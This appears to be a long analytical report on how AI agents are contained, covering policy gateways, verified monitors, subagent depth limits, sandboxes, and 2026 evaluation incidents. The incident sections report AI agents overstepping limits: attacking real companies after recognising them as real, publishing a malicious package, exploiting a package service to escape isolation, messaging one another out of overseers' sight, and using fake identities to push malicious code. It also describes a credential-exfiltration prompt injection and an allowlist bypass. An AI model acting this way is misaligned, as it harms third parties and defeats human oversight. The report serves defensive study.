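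AgentCap has two structural properties, provided that its keys stay secret and calls can't bypass the gateway. No call reaches a tool without a valid token, and a subagent can receive only an attenuated version of its parent's token, for the same action and resource and with no more time or uses. Nearly everything else is policy, since the agent can name any tool and the engine has to decide whether to refuse, much as in a system with access-control lists.

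Policies with this many conditions can contradict themselves, so AgentCap includes an analyser that checks the policy file before the agent runs. It works out which permissions an agent can hold at the same time. Suppose an agent may delete a customer's record only while it holds permission to look the customer up, and another rule forbids holding those two permissions together. The two rules make deletion impossible, though each seems reasonable on its own. The analyser compared all 28 pairs of permissions in a customer-service policy with eight permissions and found a conflict of this type, which would have stopped any agent from deleting a customer. It also lists the tasks that a policy makes impossible, and the pairs of permissions that would let an agent read sensitive data and send messages outside.

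A ban on holding such a pair of permissions works only if expired permissions still count, because the model retains what it read under a permission after that permission expires. The analyser also cannot verify that a source the policy labels as trusted is trustworthy.

The conditions can also interact in ways that block honest agents. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after a refused request. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal, such as one for failing to check the balance, lowers the score to 0.56. At the default recovery rate, the agent would then need 79 normal results in a row before it could make a payment.

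### How many rules can a program check?

All these designs need rules precise enough for software to apply. Hong and colleagues looked for such rules in 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and found that only seven of the benchmarks stated verifiable requirements. Most of the others gave the agent no safety rules, and some gave vague ones, such as telling it to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the term.

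The researchers then examined in detail the policies for an airline agent, a car voice assistant and a medical-records agent. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 88 needed only a simple check, such as comparing the customer's name with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The other five required tracking the order of events or the flow of information.

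The 74% is a rough guide to what real organisations would find. A language model wrote the medical policy for the study, and only 34 of its 57 requirements were enforceable, compared with 59 of 69 in the two policies that came with their benchmarks. The requirements that could not be enforced concerned the agent's tone, its honesty about what it knows, the order in which it asks for information, and judgement. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program cannot easily determine whether a customer has asked. A company could instead use a cruder rule that requires the exact word "compensation", but the agent would then ignore customers who phrase the request differently.

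The result also provides little evidence about general-purpose agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for such agents stated verifiable rules that applied across tasks, because nobody can list in advance what a coding assistant may need to do.

Where the rules did exist, enforcing them did not measurably reduce task success. Success rose from 59% to 72% for the voice assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical agent. The airline agent also improved, from 36% to 48% with GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% with GPT-5, but with only 50 tasks these gains could be due to chance. When a check blocked a call, the agent could see which rule the call would have broken and try something else. The checks also blocked only calls that the policy already forbade, so they interfered little with an agent doing its job correctly, whereas CaMeL restricts how the agent may plan even when nothing is wrong.

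### A theorem about payments

Checking each call on its own can miss harm that builds up over several calls. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that tracks the current state. The agent must submit each action in a fixed format. Ordinary code, not a language model, translates the action into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and a set of safety rules Φ. If not, the monitor blocks the action.

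In the main example, an agent may send payments totaling up to 500 a day. If it tries to send 600 as three payments of 200, the running totals are 200, 400 and 600, so the monitor blocks the third payment. Checking each payment separately would let all three through. The agent could also try to raise the limit, but a second rule requires privilege level 10 for that, and the agent has level 1.

The theorem states that every state the agent reaches satisfies Φ. The proof goes step by step:

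```
Start:     state s₀ satisfies Φ.
Step:      suppose state sₖ satisfies Φ, and the agent requests an action.
  Blocked: nothing changes, so sₖ₊₁ = sₖ, which satisfies Φ.
  Allowed: the solver has checked the result, so sₖ₊₁ satisfies Φ.
```

The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds however capable or malicious the model is. But the theorem assumes complete mediation. If the agent also has a command line and the bank's password, it can make payments that bypass the monitor and never enter the running total. Zhang (2026) makes the same point in *Agent libOS* about a system that checks agents' requests similarly, noting that a refusal shows only that the system stopped one particular action, and that other routes to the same effect may remain open.

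Wu and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot alter the rules and that the formula describing an action completely determines the next state. The second assumption is necessary because a solver that checks for consistency tests only whether some possible outcome obeys the rules. If the translation left out the amount of a payment, the solver could fill in a harmless amount and approve the payment.

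In tests with payments, the monitor made no mistakes with any of the five models that produced usable runs, while language models acting as judges were right between 43% and 100% of the time. The scenario was small and the researchers built it around the rules, so the result mostly confirms that the software does what the theorem describes. Each solver check took less than half a millisecond.

The theorem covers only the rules that someone wrote. No rule in the example restricts who receives the money, so an injected instruction can make the agent send the full 500 to an attacker without breaking any rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit such omissions, and they recommend the method for a small number of critical rules rather than for everything an agent might do.

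Coding agents are hard to constrain because much of what they write is itself instructions for a computer. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the parts of a request separately. The name of a failed file may come from an error log, but the choice of tool and the approval of a change may not. Each code change must also be authorised for its exact effect. In 400 coding episodes, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks (58%). This guarantee also depends on complete mediation and a correct policy. It covers only whether the agent had the authority to make a change, so an authorised change can still introduce a bug.

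## What do shipped AI agents rule out by design, and what do they leave to settings?

CaMeL, TACIT and AgentCap are research systems. The makers of shipped agents serve many users with different needs, and they can turn a fixed rule into a setting, or the reverse, in any release.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and examines eight of them twice, about three months apart. Over that time, developers moved rules about the agent's behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration. By the earlier definition this is progress, because a setting, unlike a prompt, can make an action impossible. But developers have also turned some rules that were part of the program, such as limits on delegation, into settings.

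### How subagents gained subagents

A subagent in Claude Code works in its own context and returns a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. Until June 2026, subagents could not start other subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, an independent guide, calls this rule absolute. Anthropic's documentation presented it as a way to prevent infinite nesting.

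In the week of 8 June, Anthropic (2026) let Claude Code subagents start subagents of their own, with a cap of five levels. The company wanted the cap to prevent runaway trees of agents, but at first it covered only background subagents, which run while the main conversation continues. Foreground subagents could form chains of any length until a fix about a week later, according to release notes reproduced by Matins (2026), a site that summarises Claude Code updates.

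Anthropic's changelog records several more changes to subagent limits that summer. On 17 July, it limited each session to 200 subagents to stop runaway delegation loops. On 21 July, it turned nesting off by default and allowed at most 20 subagents to run at once. On 24 July, it turned nesting back on, with a default depth of three. On 7 August, it removed the limit of 200 so that users could keep starting subagents in long sessions. Anthropic's current manual page, *Create custom subagents*, explains how users can change the depth with an environment variable or forbid delegation altogether.

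OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in one step. The source code used to contain a constant that fixed the depth at one, so a user who wanted more had to edit and rebuild the program. *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a change to that code, replaced the constant with a setting that has the same default and a minimum of one. The rule against nesting with Codex's own tools used to be structural for anyone who ran the released program, but is now configurable for anyone who can edit the configuration file.

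Anthropic's example of nesting is a reviewer that starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. Without nesting, the reviewer has to verify every problem itself or leave that to the main agent. OpenAI's *Subagents*, however, recommends a depth of one unless the user specifically needs more, because a broad instruction to delegate could otherwise repeat at every level and waste tokens, time and computing power.

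These arguments are mostly about cost and convenience. Twenty subagents in one sandbox can reach no more files than a single agent can, so the makers could relax the rule without changing a security boundary, although a person then has more agents to supervise. The changes also show that the maker belongs in the set of actors A, because an update could remove Claude Code's old rule from a company that relied on it, even if nobody there changed a setting.

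### How many agents a depth limit allows

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can work with a person's files, email and other accounts. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five, which is also the maximum. The defaults of the three products compare as follows, with Anthropic's values from November 2026, OpenClaw's from October and OpenAI's from June:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
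|---|---|---|---|
| Default depth | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Depths a user can choose | 1 upwards | 1 upwards | 1 to 5 |
| Default limit on agents at one time | 20 running per session | 6 open threads | 5 active children per agent |

If every agent has b active children and the depth is d, the main agent has this many descendants:

```
b + b² + … + b^d  =  b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

OpenClaw's defaults, b = 5 and d = 5:
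5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125  =  3,905
```

With a limit of five children per agent, the main agent could have five descendants at a depth of one and 155 at a depth of three. Raising OpenClaw's limit on children to its maximum of 20 and keeping the depth at five allows 3,368,420. Few tasks would give agents reason to reach these limits, and model costs or the computer's memory would probably stop the growth much earlier. Still, a user who sees two settings of 5 may not realise that together they permit thousands of agents.

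A limit on the number of agents running at once can prevent this, depending on what it counts. In September 2026, OpenClaw had a global limit of eight running subagents. By October, the limit of eight applied separately to each agent that starts subagents, so it no longer capped the total across the tree. An agent can have only five active children by default, so the new limit has no effect unless someone raises that default.

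Claude Code's limit of 20 running subagents covers the whole session, however deeply they are nested. But resuming a finished subagent counts toward the limit without being checked against it, and Anthropic does not enforce the limit in a mode called ultracode. A session can also start any number of subagents over time, as long as enough earlier ones have finished.

### Delegation without the delegation tool

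Claude Code doesn't give subagents at the depth limit the Agent tool, which starts other subagents. (A fork, which is a subagent with a copy of the whole conversation, still has the tool but gets an error when it uses it.) Codex removes its equivalent tool and also checks the depth when an agent tries to start another. Removing the tool is much stronger than instructing an agent not to delegate, because injected text cannot restore a missing tool.

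But most coding agents also have a shell, which can start other programs. The command `claude -p` starts a new Claude Code session that needs no user. The documented depth limit counts layers below a main conversation, and the new session has its own main conversation, so the count would presumably restart. Anthropic's changelog for 3 November 2026 includes a setting for such nested sessions. An agent with a shell could also start another company's agent or write a short script that calls a model.

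Other limits can stop an agent from starting another agent through the shell. The new agent needs a network connection to reach its model, unless the model runs on the same computer, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty network allowlist. If the sandbox is off, or its owner has allowed the model's address, removing the Agent tool does not prevent delegation. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has no subagent feature, but its only tool is a shell, which it could use to start another agent.

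The subagent may not need a shell, because it can report that the task needs more subagents and its parent may start them. A program in a capability system can act as a proxy for another in much the same way. Since August 2026, Claude Code sessions can also message one another, so an agent may be able to hand work to a session that is already running.

Removing the tool therefore guarantees only that the agent cannot start subagents with that tool. To rule out all delegation, a designer would also have to control the agent's messages to other agents and either remove the shell or deny model access to every program it starts.

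File access has the same gap. Anthropic's manual gives an example of a code-reviewing subagent that lacks the tools for editing and writing files, but Anthropic warns that it can still change files through the shell. Another example subagent has only tools for reading and searching, so it cannot change the code it reviews.

AgentCap always gives a subagent narrower rights than its parent, but shipped agents sometimes do not. A subagent in Claude Code inherits most of the main conversation's tools by default, and its definition can add outside tools that the main conversation lacks. If the user has chosen the mode that bypasses permissions, subagents run in that mode too, even if their definitions specify a stricter one. Codex likewise applies the sandbox choices a user makes during a session to new subagents, whatever their own files specify. In OpenClaw, every subagent can fall back on a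 shared set of login details, which are a form of ambient authority, and no setting prevents this.

### Three ways to isolate an agent

Limits on files, credentials and networks matter more for security than the number of agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company isolates code in three products. The claude.ai website is mainly for chat but can also run code, Claude Code is for developers, and Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work.

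| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, in a sandbox | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Access to files on the user's computer | None | Can read most files and write in the workspace | Only folders that the user shares |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing about individual commands | Shell commands that need approval | Which folders and services to connect |
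| Cost of isolation | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

The container on claude.ai has the simplest guarantee. It is not connected to the user's disk, so no setting available to the user or the model can let a command there delete the user's files. Anthropic still has to protect its own servers and keep customers' containers apart. The drawbacks are that the agent cannot work directly on a project on the user's computer and that the container's files last only for the session.

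Claude Code needs access to the user's projects and programs, so Anthropic relies partly on the user's judgement. Developers can usually read a shell command and recognise a dangerous one, but many office workers cannot. Anthropic gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in a folder and its subfolders. Asking these users to approve such a command provides little protection, so Cowork started with a boundary that did not depend on anyone understanding commands.

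Cowork's virtual machine has its own operating system kernel and can use only the parts of the user's disk that Cowork connects to it. The user's passwords stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a token with limited rights that lasts for one session. Because these passwords never enter the virtual machine, a compromised agent cannot leak them. It can still damage files in a shared folder, but the user can limit this by making the folder read-only or forbidding deletion.

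Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they should hold even if the agent takes full control of the system inside. The other four run inside and might fail in that case. Anthropic kept those four small and relies on the outer two for most of the protection.

### What permission prompts can and cannot do

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files without asking but needed the user's approval to write to a file, run a shell command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so judging how well users catch mistakes would require knowing how often they approve harmful ones. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew.

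Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step. This works only if the user notices a problem in time, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups.

Anthropic then added the sandbox, which lets commands run without asking the user as long as they stay within its limits on writing and network access. Permission prompts fell by 84%, so users might read the remaining ones more carefully. The figure does not show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

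For many users, the classifier in auto mode now handles most of the remaining requests. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans from 14 August. According to the May article, the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. If those misses are independent, it has about a 16% chance of catching ten such actions in a row. Anthropic therefore treats the classifier as an additional layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

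An internal test in February 2026 showed a weakness that neither prompts nor a better classifier would reliably fix. A researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a set of instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked ordinary, but one step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The employee ran them. When Anthropic reran the same instructions 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

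The success rate of 24 out of 25 is for a single prompt, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed in general. The attack worked because Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that depart from what the user asked, and here the user had supplied the harmful instruction. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would probably have followed them too. A network limit would have stopped the upload regardless of who had asked for it, and a file limit would have kept the agent from reading the credentials.

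Claude Code's sandbox provides the network limit by default, but for the file limit users need the credential rules mentioned earlier, which Anthropic added in June 2026. On Linux, a later version can instead show the agent a fake credential, while a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real one into permitted requests. An attacker who injects instructions may still misuse the agent's account access through those requests but cannot steal the credential and use it elsewhere. Both protections are configurable limits because the user has to choose which files to protect.

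### What an allowlisted domain grants

The network limit can also fail even when every part of it works as intended. Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, because the product cannot work without Anthropic's own service. An outside party reported an attack that used this address to steal files.

The attack began with a file in the user's shared folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential that lets a program use an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

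Much like the operating system in Hardy's story of the confused deputy, the proxy compared a name with a list but did not check whose authority the request carried. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now considers it closer to a grant of capability, since each entry gives the agent every function it can reach at that address. An owner who adds a domain name grants a broad right, often without knowing everything it includes. The name itself is not strictly a capability token, though, because anyone can type one.

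The length of an allowlist is a poor measure of how strict it is. One entry for a site where anyone can store files may be more useful to an attacker than fifty entries for sites that only publish documents. An unchanged list can also come to permit more if the owner of a listed site adds a way to upload files or send messages.

Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which inspects traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token. It therefore rejects requests that use the attacker's key. In capability terms, this attenuated the grant from the whole service to one account. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Anthropic could write this check because it runs the service and issues the tokens. Someone who permits an agent to reach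 another company's site would need a similar check for that site, and may not know which of its functions are dangerous.

Across the three products, the established isolation software, including the virtual machine software and the container system, held up. The failures came from code Anthropic wrote around it, especially the allowlist proxy. This is one company's account of the problems it knows about, but it fits the older advice to keep the trusted computing base small. Attackers have also had many years to find flaws in the established software.

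### The exception that nobody could grant

Claude Code's harness can let a command run outside the sandbox, for instance when a tired user approves the retry. In the first version of Cowork, no program could grant such an exception. The whole agent, including the loop that reads the model's output and calls its tools, ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary user. By the earlier definition, confinement to the virtual machine was structural relative to Claude and to anyone who could influence its text.

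The design was less reliable than Anthropic wanted. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not start either, and Cowork became unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine but kept running code inside it. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic believes this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach.

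That argument is convincing for code the agent runs. A shell command does not gain access to the user's computer just because the loop that forwards it has moved there. But the loop now processes text that an attacker may have influenced, so a bug in it could do more damage than before. The current version also relies on the loop to send every command to the virtual machine, which makes the loop part of the trusted computing base. The first version had no loop on the host to trust.

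Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These programs give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates could break them, and some had to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to permit. The argument about code inside the virtual machine does not apply to these servers, so Anthropic replaced a structural limit with a setting.

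The virtual machine also hides the agent's actions from security software, which companies noticed when they evaluated Cowork. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, but it detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve logs of the agent's actions afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company whose rules require it to monitor every computer may have to choose between stronger isolation and a better view of what the agent is doing.

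### Rules that matched nothing

Settings can fail even when their owner has written them correctly. Matins reported that some permission rules with wildcards had no effect in Claude Code until a release in June 2026. For example, a rule that denied access to `secrets-*/config.json` blocked nothing. Subagents could also use models that a company had excluded. The release that fixed these errors also introduced nested subagents.

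Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default because a broken deny rule is harder to notice than a broken allow rule.

The files that define subagents have the same asymmetry. An owner can list the tools a subagent may use or the tools it may not. If the owner misspells every name on the list of permitted tools, Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent and displays an error. But if the owner misspells `disallowedTools`, the field for forbidden tools, Claude Code ignores the field without an error and the subagent keeps the tools the owner meant to forbid. Recent versions record the mistake in a debugging log, but this helps only owners who already suspect a problem. Claude Code does now warn at startup when a deny rule in its main settings names an unknown tool.

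A setting's safety also depends on who can change it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a project for others to download. The file set a command to run automatically, and Claude Code ran it before the question about trust appeared. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has answered.

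Later releases stopped project files from controlling some settings. A downloaded project can no longer turn on remote control of a session or replace a search program that the sandbox uses. Users and administrators can still change these settings, so they remain configurable limits, but the limits are now structural for a stranger who writes a project and hopes someone will open it.

Anthropic has loosened other controls. Claude can write extensions to Claude Code, called mods, and since 9 November 2026 these have turned on without asking the user in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permissions. Claude Code also no longer shows a permission prompt when a mod uses a tool, even if the user has written a rule that asks for one. Rules that deny an action still apply, as do an organisation's policies. Users who relied on permission prompts to stop an action therefore lost more protection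 than those who had written a rule denying it.

### Configuration in OpenClaw-like agents

Agents like OpenClaw leave even more to their users. They run on a computer the user controls, connect to the user's accounts and can install skills from strangers. A skill is a set of instructions for a task and sometimes includes programs.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four such agents, each the most popular project of its type on GitHub: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest capabilities, and the researchers concluded that running the agents safely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

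Some of the problems were structural, so no setting could fully correct them. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same model context. They also checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed input, whereas an operating system puts such checks in the kernel, out of reach of the programs it restrains. Pirch and colleagues think that established operating-system methods could fix many of the vulnerabilities, but that some things people want these agents to do are insecure by design.

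The study covered only four agents, too few to show how often such products fail, and it left out coding agents because their makers control the environment more tightly. The configuration problem it found is still serious for agents that attract users by being easy to install. Evidence on default settings suggests most owners will change little, so a safe configuration that takes an expert to find will protect few of them.

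## What happened in 2026 when AI agents reached networks they were meant to be cut off from?

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find secret text on another machine in a simulated network. To measure the model's full ability, testers usually turn off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products. They rely on the test environment to keep the attacks away from real systems.

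In 2026, agents in several tests attacked real people and organisations. At the testing company Irregular, agents used an internet connection that the testers believed was closed. OpenAI's agents got out of the company's test environment through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### An open path

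On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching the records of its own tests for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, out of 141,006 in which it could have reached the internet. Claude attacked the same organisation in four of the six, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

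Irregular built the environments for all six runs. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Both companies believed this, but after a misunderstanding between them, the machines had a live connection. The barrier therefore consisted of a misconfigured setting and the prompt's incorrect statement. That statement may have made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat every system it reached as part of the exercise.

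The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's website, so it attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

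The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, and that may have been luck. When Anthropic later restarted it from points within its run, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic first viewed the incidents as mainly operational failures, but now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model had clearly made that judgment only three times during the run.

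Another Anthropic experiment measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. No attacker had supplied a competing instruction, so the model's own recent activity was enough to weaken the reminder's effect.

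In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The company was collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident dated from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

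Other developers had similar cases at Irregular. OpenAI learned on 29 July that a misconfiguration had let its models reach the internet from an Irregular environment that their instructions described as offline. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. A source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered systems at three companies during a test in May but stopped each time after determining the company was real, according to a news report quoted by Willison.

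Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular objects to calling the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases "sandbox escapes". The objection is fair, since the agents used a connection that was already open, but it does not lessen the harm to the companies they attacked.

### A flaw in a permitted path

Agents in OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access. To give them software packages, OpenAI let them use JFrog's Artifactory, a package service that ran on OpenAI's internal network and could download packages from the internet. Keeping the agents offline therefore depended on Artifactory fetching only packages for them, which made it part of the trusted computing base. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them send their own requests through it.

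They used this access to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, because they thought it might help them pass their test. OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case of agents doing so |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
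| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an internal team notices disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds the service |
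| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's decisive alert came 54 days after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory and six days after the intrusion ended. Some people at OpenAI had known since late May that agents were getting online. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

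OpenAI's report contradicts some summaries that describe this as another misconfiguration. BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests*, for example, attributes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases to "the same configuration failure". The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI's models also had an open path in a separate incident at Irregular.

Settings played a part in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory login, and agents used it together with a flaw to become administrators. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads when it rebuilt the service, but agents got out again within two days, without needing anyone to have opened the network by mistake.

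Another barrier in the same environment failed without any software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared one Artifactory, where an agent could leave text for others to read. This is one of the obvious leaks that Lampson described. Artifactory's makers had not designed it to prevent users from communicating this way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers state that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing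 important to their conclusions.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they would have the resources of a human attacker. This access also let them download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

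Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented it.

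AISI had given these agents a task but had not told them to avoid using the open internet in this way or to refrain from deceiving people. The testers expected models with alignment training to stay within the exercise without such instructions. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) calls this an authorisation failure rather than a sandbox escape.

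AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the test itself.

### Classifying the cases

The three tests for a structural invariant give a different result for each kind of case:

| | Irregular's environments | OpenAI's own environment | AISI's environment |
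|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the limit? | Whoever configured the network | OpenAI's administrators, and later agents with administrator rights | AISI had set no limit on internet use |
| By what action? | Opening or closing the connection | Changing the network or Artifactory | None needed |
| Could the running agent take that action? | It did not need to | Partly, after exploiting flaws | It did not need to |
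| Result | A configurable limit with the wrong value | A barrier that was never structural | An expectation about the model's behaviour |

One of OpenAI's barriers did work. On 9 July, the outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through Artifactory. The controls enforced "no direct connection", but OpenAI needed the much stronger property of "no connection through any other program", which never held because of the flaws in Artifactory.

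These cases show that all three kinds of failure can happen, but they provide very little evidence of how often. Every known open-path case comes from one testing company, so the reports from four AI developers may reflect a single faulty practice. Anthropic's first count comes to about one run in 23,500, but the company does not state how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. It is also unclear how many other organisations have searched their records as thoroughly.

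AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is closer to a usable rate, because every agent had internet access. But all the runs came from one evaluation, and some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible within its intended scope.

The Hugging Face incident shows that removing direct internet access does not isolate an agent that can reach a connected service. A single case like this can refute a claim that something is impossible, but it does not show whether structural limits fail more or less often than settings.

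### What the organisations changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own service, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment, where the agent cannot take them. Testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation, and a monitor must watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works.

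Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, while a false claim, like the one at Irregular, misleads the model about its situation. But an instruction is only text in a prompt, and can lose its effect as quickly as the reminder did.

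Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. The 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Some of Anthropic's agents also began looking elsewhere when they could not reach their intended target. A solvable task gives an agent less reason to search for a path to an off-limits network, though it doesn't close any such path.

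OpenAI changed more of the system's structure. It first blocked all outbound traffic from the affected research environment and removed Artifactory from it. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Those workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some of them need. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services they can use.

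Two layers help most if they do not fail for the same reason:

```
P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)
```

Suppose each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If an attacker who breaks the first layer has a 50% chance of breaking the second, perhaps because both accept the same administrator login, the chance rises to 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. In its report, OpenAI therefore calls for controls that are independent of one another.

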